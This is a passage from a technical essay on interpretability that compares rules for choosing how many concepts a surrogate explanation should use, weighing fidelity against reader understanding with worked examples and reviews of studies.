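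When the baseline is already high, there is little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues also report the share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Going from 80% to 86%, for example, is a gain of 6 points out of a possible 20, or a normalised gain of 30%. The explanations gained 3.8 to 10.8 points, which is a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Part of the remaining gain was unattainable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Gemma 3 27B, this inconsistency would limit even a perfect predictor to a normalised gain of 91%, but the explanations reached only 35%.

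The average also hides misleading explanations. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. For someone building a surrogate, I think it matters more that 88% to 95% of the gain was available from a model with no access to the one it was explaining. A sensible account of the task helps readers predict any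 model that is good at the task, so a gain on its own doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

### The value of an explanation to an ideal reader

People also use explanations to make decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves such decisions. They compare real people with an ideal agent who knows all the relevant probabilities and always takes the best action. Its expected score is

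$$R_V=\mathbb E_v\Big[\max_a\ \mathbb E\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

where *V* is the information the agent receives, *s* is the unknown state of the world, *a* is the action and *u* is the score for taking that action in that state. The value of the information is $R_V-R_\varnothing$, where $R_\varnothing$ is the best score without it.

In their biopsy example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease. Without further information, the agent never orders a biopsy and scores 0.5. Now suppose that a scan divides the patients into two equal groups, with risks of 70% and 10%. The agent orders biopsies for the first group only:

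$$0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.5=0.60$$

The scan is therefore worth 0.10. If software highlights the important regions of the scan, the agent still scores 0.60. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the model's output can't help an ideal agent that already has both. A doctor who overlooks the warning sign and never orders a biopsy scores 0.50, and the highlighting could raise that to 0.60. All the value of an explanation comes from the reader's limits, so nobody can calculate that value from the explanation alone.

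The same framework covers simulatability. If the unknown state is the model's output on another input, and a correct prediction scores 1, the gain defined above is the average improvement in real readers' scores.

Researchers have to estimate the agent's probabilities from data, so the agent's rule can overfit. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent that uses every pixel can memorise the diagnosis for each one and get a perfect score that no doctor could match. Guo and colleagues group the inputs into clusters and estimate the probabilities within each cluster on training data. They keep the clustering with the best score on held-out data, provided that the training score isn't much higher. This is another grid search, this time over the number of clusters, and the winning score will again be somewhat too high if it comes from the same held-out data. If the clusters are too coarse, the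 agent's score will be too low, and a doctor who notices finer details could beat the supposedly ideal agent.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to a model raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7 (95% interval 3 to 10). Much of the benefit may have come from highlighting any words at all, perhaps because people then read more carefully. A test of surrogates on readers therefore needs a random-concept control, as a test of fidelity does.

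In another example, the task was to judge whether a network had learned from toxic comments, using one to five features from a sparse autoencoder. The ideal agent gained almost nothing after the third feature. A language model standing in for a person gained nothing from one or two features, 2 points from three, 3 points from four and 4 points from five. The number of concepts that helps a reader most may therefore be larger than the number needed to contain all the useful information.

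### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The original model was a network that names the scene in a photograph. Its surrogate was a weighted sum of labelled concepts, such as "bed", for each of four scenes. Three groups were given 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present in each of ten photographs. The page added up the weights of the marked concepts, and participants then chose the scene they thought the network would name. A fourth group had no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene.

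| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of a photograph's concepts that people marked. For the concept groups, a prediction is the scene that scores highest given the concepts they marked.

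Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the surrogate, given the correct concepts, agreed with the network. Fidelity on the test was therefore 100%, and anyone who marked every concept correctly would have made no mistakes. People still got more than a third of the predictions wrong, entirely because they misjudged which concepts were present, which fidelity does not measure.

People who saw more concepts took longer, with no visible improvement in their predictions. With about 31 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 25 points in scores, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The study is therefore too small to show that concepts are better than examples, or to rule out a moderate advantage for 8 concepts or for 32. It also had no group without an explanation, so it doesn't measure how much an explanation improves predictions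 compared with having none.

Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how often each agreed with the network. The most popular choices were 16 (33%), 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds that some methods use. They base this limit on preferences and on the decline in recognition, because nobody did the prediction task with more than 32. I think the results favour a smaller number, since people with 8 concepts predicted about as well as people with 32 and took less than half the time.

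The limit probably depends on how the surrogate presents its concepts. Someone using a decision tree has to check only the concepts on one path, which may partly explain why the tree helped people more than the weighted sum in Mutahar and Miller's study. Concepts found by clustering may be harder to recognise than "bed", because they come without names. The study's participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

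### Setting understandability by hand

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, turned the number of concepts into one of several settings that users can choose for themselves. Their method explains image networks with labelled concepts. The user sets K and decides whether each concept is simply present or absent, has a probability, or can take any value. The user also decides whether the surrogate must match the network's whole output or only its top class. Training then minimises

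$$\lambda_1L_{\text{mimic}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{align}}$$

where $L_{\text{mimic}}$ measures the surrogate's disagreement with the network and $L_{\text{align}}$ measures how poorly the concepts match people's labels. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two. Training starts with all the concepts and gradually forces the weakest ones to zero until K remain.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used 16 concepts to explain whether a network classed a scene as indoor or outdoor. The surrogate's average distance from the network's output was 0.93 when concepts could take any value and 4.20 when they could only be present or absent. For 16 groups of scenes and 32 concepts, the distances were 1.26 and 2.95. They describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and understandability, but it isn't smooth, since using probabilities as the concept values on the indoor-outdoor task gave a distance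 of 6.79, worse than either alternative. They also point out that continuous values can contain information about things other than the named concept. Some of the closer match may therefore come from this other information, as with the single "texture" number that could encode 100 classes.

Changing the settings also changes which concepts appear. When concepts were expressed as present or absent, the top three for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counts against it) and pillow if the surrogate had to match the whole output, but cap, buffet and saucepan if it had to match only the top class. For the detailed scene classes, two settings typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts. Some of this variation arises because the method drew up a separate list of candidate concepts for each way of expressing them, but that doesn't explain the bedroom difference, since both explanations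 used the same list. A user who asks for a simpler explanation might expect a shorter version of the same one but get a different one. UFO's levels of understandability are also set by definition, not by measuring what readers understood.

### Simulated readers and people

If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two values of K. Testing language models instead is much cheaper, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge in *ConSim* that nobody has shown that people would rank the explanations the same way.

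In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth tested both people and language models as readers. Access to GPT-4's explanations raised the accuracy of 28 people from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Among the language models that served as judges, a weaker one gained about 30 points on average and a stronger one 15. The comparison with people is rough, because those averages include explanations from other models and the judges could decline to guess. On the questions that people answered, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

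A simulated reader can be wrong about the size of a gain and still rank explanations correctly. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition that guarantees this. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation *i*, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the simulated reader's error in estimating it. The order of two explanations is safe if

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

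Errors that affect both explanations equally cancel out when the two are compared. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. In one of these studies, healthcare workers had used three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier. Twelve of the models tended towards the human ranking, but only five did so clearly, and Kenny and colleagues note that rankings are fragile when the differences in the human results are small.

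That is a serious problem for choosing K. People's accuracy with 8 and 16 concepts differed by only 1.6 points in the photograph study, so the simulated reader's errors at those two lengths would have to be within 1.6 points of each other to compare them reliably. They probably won't be, because a longer list takes a person more time and attention but adds little difficulty for a language model. I therefore expect that choosing K with simulated readers would give more concepts than people can use.

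Evidence from outside explanation research also supports caution about using language models in place of people. In an experiment on how people rate the accuracy of news headlines, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that language models could recover the existence and direction of an effect, but not reliably its size. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, the models' answers diverged from people's. They recommend checking models against people for every new use.

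A builder can still use simulated readers to discard explanations that do no better than random concepts or class names. A small study with people to choose the number of concepts to display should compare values that are far apart, such as 8 and 32, because it would be unlikely to detect a difference between 8 and 10.

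## Selection rules that weigh fidelity against complexity

Few builders can run a study with readers for every model they explain, so most have to choose K, the number of concepts, from scores they can compute. Suppose that a builder has fitted five surrogates to a model with two classes and checked each one on the same 400 validation inputs:

| K | Fidelity | Disagreements | Gain over previous K |
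|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 80 | – |
| 4 | 0.88 | 48 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 36 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 32 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.925 | 30 | 0.005 |

Maximising fidelity picks 32 concepts, although the last 16 remove only two disagreements. Each alternative rule weighs a small gain like this against something different.

### The smallest number that is faithful enough

The simplest alternative sets a minimum fidelity *t* and takes the shortest explanation that reaches it:

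$$\hat K_t=\min\{K: F_{\text{val}}(g_K)\ge t\}$$

With *t* = 0.90 this rule picks 8 concepts, and with *t* = 0.915 it picks 16. The rationale is that once a surrogate agrees with the model often enough for the reader's purpose, more concepts only take up the reader's time. GLGExplainer's developers followed an informal version of the rule when they chose the smallest satisfactory number of prototypes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for it. Labels from a trained model normally contain no noise, so the user can state how much misfit is acceptable and doesn't have to trade fit against simplicity.

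If *t* is 0.95, no candidate qualifies, which is useful because the builder then knows to try another kind of surrogate. Maximisation would have returned one of the five anyway. The data don't determine *t*, though. One wrong output in ten may be too many for somebody who explains loan refusals but acceptable to a developer who wants a rough picture of a network.

A surrogate can also pass by chance. One with a true fidelity of 0.88 would reach 0.90 on 400 inputs about one time in eight. To guard against this, the builder can require the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to reach *t*. With 400 inputs and a threshold of 0.90, only the surrogate with 32 concepts passes, since its lower limit is 0.903 and the limit for 16 concepts is 0.898. With 4,000 inputs and the same fidelities, the surrogate with 8 concepts also passes, so labelling more inputs can lead to a shorter explanation.

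Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, applied a threshold to explanations in words. The models they explained were formulas that a program had fitted to data. One language model described the formula, and another tried to reconstruct it from the description. The description passed if the reconstructed formula was never off by more than 2% of the data's standard deviation on 200 inputs. If it failed, the first language model wrote a more detailed one. There were five levels of detail, from a sentence about the overall trend to an account of every term.

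Of 250 runs, 84% ended with a description that passed, and about two-thirds of those needed only the first or second level. The correlation between a formula's size and the level it needed was just 0.28, so size accounts for about 8% of the variation, even though longer formulas ought to need more detail. On four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas, so a run could end at a high level because the language models had done badly at the lower ones. The correlation may understate the link, because failed runs have no final level to include and the dataset with the lowest pass rate (62%) had some of the longest formulas.

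The same thing can happen to a builder who raises K one step at a time and stops at the first success. If fitting involves random starts, it makes sense to try each K several times before raising it. The reconstruction test was also somewhat lenient, because after a wrong attempt the program gave the second language model the size of its error, which an ordinary reader wouldn't have. Mayrhuber and colleagues didn't test the descriptions on people.

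The threshold rule removes concepts that the stated purpose doesn't require, but it can't detect concepts that covertly encode the answer. A rule of this kind selected the one-pixel explanations described earlier, which encoded the digit in the pixel's position.

### Within one standard error of the best

The one-standard-error rule takes its tolerance from the uncertainty in the winning score:

$$\hat K_{\text{1SE}}=\min\{K: F_{\text{val}}(g_K)\ge F_{\text{val}}(g_{K^*})-\text{SE}(K^*)\}$$

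Here $K^*$ is the number of concepts chosen by maximising fidelity. In the example, the standard error of its fidelity is $\sqrt{0.925\times0.075/400}=0.0132$, so the cutoff, one standard error below 0.925, is 0.9118. The surrogate with 16 concepts passes and the one with eight narrowly fails, so the rule picks 16. If the eight-concept surrogate had matched the model on one more input, its fidelity would have been 0.9125 and the rule would have picked eight.

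Breiman and colleagues applied the one-standard-error rule to regression trees in 1984. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), they reported that it reduced the trees' instability, and it suits people who care more about a simple description than about the best possible predictions. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule chose models half the size of those with the lowest error. The tolerance of one standard error is a convention. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) compares it to the 5% level in significance tests, which also has no justification from first principles.

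The rule also does not account for the candidates all sharing the same validation inputs. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of the error this can cause, in a task where the rule decides how many resonances, or peaks, to include in a curve that describes how atomic nuclei react. The original rule selected far too few, while a modified rule that accounts for the shared data came very close to the true number.

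For surrogates, the builder can make the paired comparison described earlier, using the standard error of the difference:

$$\text{SE}_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n^2}\right)}$$

where *b* is the number of inputs that only the larger surrogate matches and *c* the number that only the smaller one matches. Suppose that *b* is 4 and *c* is 2 for the surrogates with 32 and 16 concepts. The standard error is then 0.0061, which is more than the difference of 0.005, and the builder keeps 16. If the larger surrogate instead matches everything the smaller one does plus two more inputs, the standard error is 0.0035 and 32 concepts win. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) uses a similar comparison to choose between maps of distant planets, and prefers the simpler map when the scores are within one standard error of each other.

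The choice also depends on the number of validation inputs, which is a more basic problem. With the same five fidelities, the ordinary rule picks 8 concepts on 200 inputs, 16 on 400 and 32 on 4,000. The builder can usually label thousands of inputs by running the model, and the more they label, the closer the rule comes to picking the highest fidelity. The rule guards against a surrogate that scored highest by chance, but with enough inputs it accepts a real gain of 0.005 that is useless to readers.

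### Where the curve levels off

A plateau rule stops when the next candidate adds too little. If the candidates in order of size are $K_1, K_2, \dots$, then

$$\hat K_\delta=\min\{K_j: F_{\text{val}}(g_{K_{j+1}})-F_{\text{val}}(g_{K_j})<\delta\}$$

With δ = 0.02 the rule picks 8 concepts, and with δ = 0.04 it picks 4. Unlike the one-standard-error rule, it doesn't move towards 32 as the validation set grows. The result depends on the spacing of the candidates, since trying every whole number from 2 to 32 makes the steps smaller and may end the search sooner.

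People often look for the elbow, the point where the curve bends most, to avoid setting δ. One way to find it is to draw a straight line from the curve's first point to its last and take the candidate highest above the line. In the example, this gives K = 8, or K = 4 if the horizontal axis shows doublings of K instead of K itself. Adding a candidate with 128 concepts and a fidelity of 0.925 moves the elbow on the ordinary axis to K = 16, even though the first five surrogates are unchanged.

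Measured curves don't always have an elbow. Kumar and Ahuja repeated their SURF comparison of seven explanation methods with increasing numbers of concepts. Four methods (CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE) barely improved or got worse on at least one of the two error measures. Sparse autoencoders improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and its successor HU-MCD improved steadily and levelled off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest the start of the plateau as a natural number of concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful with few concepts and MCD with many, so a builder who chooses a method before tuning the number of concepts could end up with the wrong one.

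A flat curve can also mean that a method has failed. With five concepts per class, ConceptSHAP's explanations had a probability error of 0.882, about the same as the fully random explanation in the sanity check (0.883). Because further concepts would add little, a plateau rule would choose a small K for an explanation that is no better than chance. Requiring a minimum fidelity would prevent this. Comparing plateaus between methods also needs care, because a concept in MCD is a set of directions in the network's activations, while in ICE it is a single direction, so five MCD concepts can hold much more than five ICE concepts.

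*ExplainReduce* has some of the clearest plateaus. It starts with about 500 local surrogates, each fitted around one input, and builds a short list by repeatedly adding the surrogate that improves the list most. On several datasets, a list of five came close to or exceeded the fidelity of all 500 on test data, and further additions changed little. On artificial data made from four groups, each with its own linear rule, the method recovered rules close to the original four. Each longer list contains the shorter ones, so a reader who asks for more detail gets additions to the same explanation.

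But the reader also has to know which of the five surrogates applies to a new input. *ExplainReduce* finds the most similar training input and uses the surrogate that best fits the model's output for that input. The explanation therefore includes the assignment of training inputs to surrogates, which is left out if we count only the five surrogates.

### Adding a second score

Instead of limiting complexity directly, a builder can add a score for something that tends to suffer as K grows:

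$$\hat K=\arg\max_K\big[F_{\text{val}}(g_K)+\lambda S(g_K)\big]$$

The weight λ sets how much fidelity the builder would give up for a better second score. Suppose *S* measures how often the concepts agree with people's labels, and is 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.70 for the five surrogates in the example. With equal weights the rule picks 8 concepts, with λ = 0.1 it picks 16, and with λ = 2 it picks 4.

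*DiConStruct* gives fidelity and concept accuracy equal weight. Its concepts come with the data and their number is fixed, so it uses the sum of the two scores to choose other settings. In the bird experiment, the paper compares global versions of the explainer, whose weights are the same for every photograph, with local versions, whose weights change from one photograph to the next. Average concept accuracy on the validation data was between 75.1% and 75.6% for all versions, while fidelity was about 93% for the global versions and 99% for the local ones. The sum therefore favours the local versions almost entirely because of fidelity, even though the two scores are weighted equally.

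In the local versions, the function that sets the weights receives the original model's score, which is the number the surrogate is supposed to predict. *DiConStruct* gives this as the reason for their higher fidelity. An ordinary network trained only to imitate the model reached 96% fidelity, less than the local versions, even though it didn't have to use concepts. Measuring concept accuracy can't reveal the problem, because the concepts may be labelled correctly even when the weights contain the information about the score.

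A second score can also show when high average fidelity is misleading. *ExplainReduce* measures coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one surrogate on the list comes within a set error of the model. On census data, a single linear surrogate had a lower average error on test inputs than the full set of local surrogates, but it covered only about 60% of the inputs. To combine the two measures, *ExplainReduce* converts the error into the share of a baseline error that the list removes, which puts both on a similar scale, and weights them equally. The results didn't depend much on the weights.

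Even with a common scale, a sum lets a high score on one measure offset a poor score on the other. Separate minimums prevent that. *Heterogeneous Variational Inference for Markov Degradation Hazard Models* (2026) uses them to divide 280 pumps into clusters by how fast they wear out, because the usual statistical scores may favour five clusters, some with only two or three pumps. A cluster count qualifies if its score is within 50 points of the best, every cluster contains at least 5% of the pumps, and neighbouring clusters differ in deterioration rate by at least 16%. Typical scores ranged from 19,788 to 19,850, so a tolerance of 50 excludes very little, and the other two conditions probably determine most of the choice.

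### Concepts that come back on new data

If a second sample of training inputs would have produced different concepts, readers may be learning about the sample. To measure this, the builder draws *B* samples from the training inputs, finds K concepts in each, pairs up the most similar concepts and averages the similarity:

$$S(K)=\frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{a<b}\text{sim}\big(E_K^{(a)},E_K^{(b)}\big)$$

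where $E_K^{(a)}$ is the explanation from sample *a*. Maximising this score alone would be a mistake, since an explanation with a single cluster is always perfectly stable. The usual remedy is to maximise stability among explanations that reach a minimum fidelity.

Suppose the training inputs in the example fall into four broad groups, each with four subgroups. The stability scores for the five values of K might then be 0.95, 0.93, 0.62, 0.84 and 0.50. Eight clusters score low because they split the groups in arbitrary ways that change from sample to sample. With a minimum fidelity of 0.90, the rule picks 16 concepts, while the threshold rule would pick eight despite their low stability, so stability can justify a longer explanation.

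Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, use this approach to choose the width of the neighbourhood for LIME, the program for local linear surrogates. LIME generates random inputs and gives more weight to those near the explained one. In a narrow neighbourhood only a few inputs count, so repeated runs can give different coefficients. In a wide one the coefficients settle down, but a straight line fits the model less well. Visani and colleagues let the user set a required fit, $\tilde R^2$, and look for the widest neighbourhood that meets it. Their search maximises

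$$\ell(w)=\tilde R^2-\big|R^2(w)-\tilde R^2\big|$$

where *w* is the width. With a required fit of 0.9, a neighbourhood with a fit of 0.95 scores only 0.85, which pushes the search towards wider ones.

The formula works if fit always falls as the neighbourhood widens. Visani and colleagues observed this on average for a curve with one input feature. If a model behaves less regularly, several widths could have a fit of 0.9, and the search might return a narrow one. Much of the instability comes from LIME's random inputs, so generating more of them is an easier remedy. Widening the neighbourhood makes more sense once extra inputs stop helping.

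In a medical example with a target of 0.9, one more year of age raised the predicted risk of death by 3.56 units for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. Explanations of different people can differ like this because stability here is measured across repeated explanations of the same person. The rule detects concepts and coefficients that change with the random sample, but not errors that every sample repeats.

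### Counting bits

Minimum description length puts fidelity and complexity into the same unit. Imagine sending the model's 400 labels to somebody who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit the surrogate first, followed by a list of the inputs on which it is wrong:

$$L(K)=cK+d_K\log_2 n$$

where *c* is the number of bits per concept, $d_K$ the number of disagreements and *n* the number of inputs. With two classes, naming an input is enough to correct its label, and naming one of 400 inputs takes log₂ 400 = 8.64 bits. The best K gives the shortest message:

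| K | Corrections | Total at 12 bits per concept | Total at 4 bits per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 691.5 | 715.5 | 699.5 |
| 4 | 414.9 | 462.9 | 430.9 |
| 8 | 311.2 | **407.2** | 343.2 |
| 16 | 276.6 | 468.6 | **340.6** |
| 32 | 259.3 | 643.3 | 387.3 |

At 12 bits per concept the rule selects 8 concepts, and at 4 bits it selects 16. Going from 8 to 16 saves four corrections, or 34.6 bits, so it is worthwhile only if each added concept takes less than 4.3 bits. The rule selects 8 concepts for any value between 4.3 and 25.9 bits per concept, so a builder who can't justify an exact value may still be able to justify that range.

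The number of bits needed to specify a concept depends on what the receiver already has. Picking a concept from a shared list takes 4 bits if the list has 16 concepts and 12 bits if it has 4,096. Without a shared list, the sender would have to describe each concept in full. A direction among 768 activations, at 7 bits per number, takes 5,376 bits, and when each concept takes that many, the rule picks two concepts.

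The code for the corrections matters just as much. Listing the corrected inputs by number wastes bits on encoding their order, which is irrelevant. A code that transmits only the set needs about 171 bits for 36 corrections instead of 311. With that code, the rule picks 4 concepts if each takes 12 bits and 8 if each takes 4 bits. The number of inputs matters too. With 4,000 inputs, the same fidelities and the original code, the rule picks 32 concepts even at 12 bits each, because the sender transmits the concepts only once but sends corrections for every batch of inputs.

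A builder who uses description length therefore still has to judge how hard a concept is for a reader to understand, and makes that judgement in choosing the code. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity of an explanation depends on the person who interprets it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise the same issue by asking what kind of description should be short. They developed a way to group small pieces of a language model's parameters by description length, but seldom needed it because most of the pieces were interpretable on their own.

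#### Sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to sparse autoencoders. For each token, the message has to name the active features and give their strengths, which takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits. $L_0$ is the number of active features, *B* the bits per strength and *D* the number of features in the dictionary. An autoencoder for GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000, at 7 bits per strength, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. The comparison flatters the autoencoder, as Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

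The 1,405 bits also exclude the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 directions with 768 numbers each take about 134 million bits, so the autoencoder saves bits overall only after about 34,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore the dictionary's size because it becomes negligible on a large dataset. But a reader who wants to understand one prediction may spend most of their effort learning what the features mean.

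Their selection rule first sets a tolerance for the loss, which can be the reconstruction error or the change in the language model's own predictions. It then picks the autoencoder with the shortest description among those within the tolerance. On handwritten digits, it picked an autoencoder whose features look like pen strokes. With more active features, the autoencoders learned small fragments or blurry patterns, and with fewer, they learned features that resembled whole digits from the data. People would probably make the same choice, but the evidence is a visual impression from a single small dataset.

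Minimising description length also avoids a problem with counting active features. Suppose two properties, A and B, are independent and each present in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can have one feature for each property, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both", which lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19. A rule that minimises this number always selects the three features. Coding each feature separately takes 0.94 bits per input with two features and 0.95 with three, so minimising description length selects two. If the properties occur together in 8% of inputs, and each is still present in 10%, three features take only 0.69 bits while two still take 0.94, so minimising description length selects three.

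#### Penalties in place of a grid

Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, build the trade-off into training. Their method describes each item of data as a weighted sum of dictionary entries by minimising

$$\lVert X-DR\rVert_F^2+\lambda_1\lVert R\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_k\lVert r_k\rVert_\infty$$

where *X* is the data, *D* the dictionary, *R* the table of weights and $r_k$ the weights of entry *k* across all items. The first term measures the error, the second adds up the weights, and the third adds up the largest weight of each entry, which is zero only if no item uses the entry. Zhao and colleagues interpret the three terms as the lengths of the corrections, the codes for individual items and the dictionary.

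On small patches of photographs, the method used 19 entries and had an error of 0.099, while two sparse autoencoders used 56 and 61 entries and had errors of 0.106 and 0.104. The difference in error may not be meaningful, since repeated runs of the new method varied by about 0.009. These errors measure how accurately the patches were reconstructed, so they don't show how well a short dictionary would explain a model's outputs.

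Zhao and colleagues also compute the penalties from the data instead of running a grid search. Their computed value for $\lambda_1$ was 1.31, close to the 1.33 that a grid search found best. They use a similar calculation for the threshold above which an entry counts as active, but its derivation has a flaw. The quantity they want to minimise rises as the threshold increases from zero, then falls back to zero as the last entries drop out. Their equation finds the only turning point, which is a maximum. The reconstruction error in their experiments was still lowest near the computed threshold, so the rule may work for reasons other than the ones they derive.

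### Concepts that pass every rule

Now suppose the builder in the example finds two clusters that merely restate the model's two labels, like the cat, dog and horse clusters described earlier, and match those labels on 396 of the 400 inputs. Their fidelity is 0.99, and adding more clusters barely improves it. The threshold, one-standard-error and plateau rules all pick these two clusters, which are also likely to be very stable. Description length favours them most strongly, because at 12 bits per concept the whole message takes 59 bits, compared with 407 for the best of the original five.

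A second score helps only if restating the output can't satisfy it. Concept accuracy might work if people have labelled things like wings and beaks, but it would reward the clusters if the labels include the classes themselves. Subtracting the fidelity of random concepts doesn't help either, as noted earlier. A better second score is the reader's gain over the model's bare output. The builder can then take the smallest K that meets two minimums:

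$$\hat K=\min\{K: F_{\text{val}}(g_K)\ge t\ \text{ and }\ G_Q(g_K)\ge \gamma\}$$

where $G_Q$ is the gain defined earlier and γ is the smallest gain worth having. The two clusters fail the second condition. If the eight-concept surrogate raises readers' correct predictions from 60% to 70% and γ is 5 points, it passes both. Testing the gain for every K would take many readers, so the builder can start with the smallest K that is faithful enough and test a larger one only if it fails.
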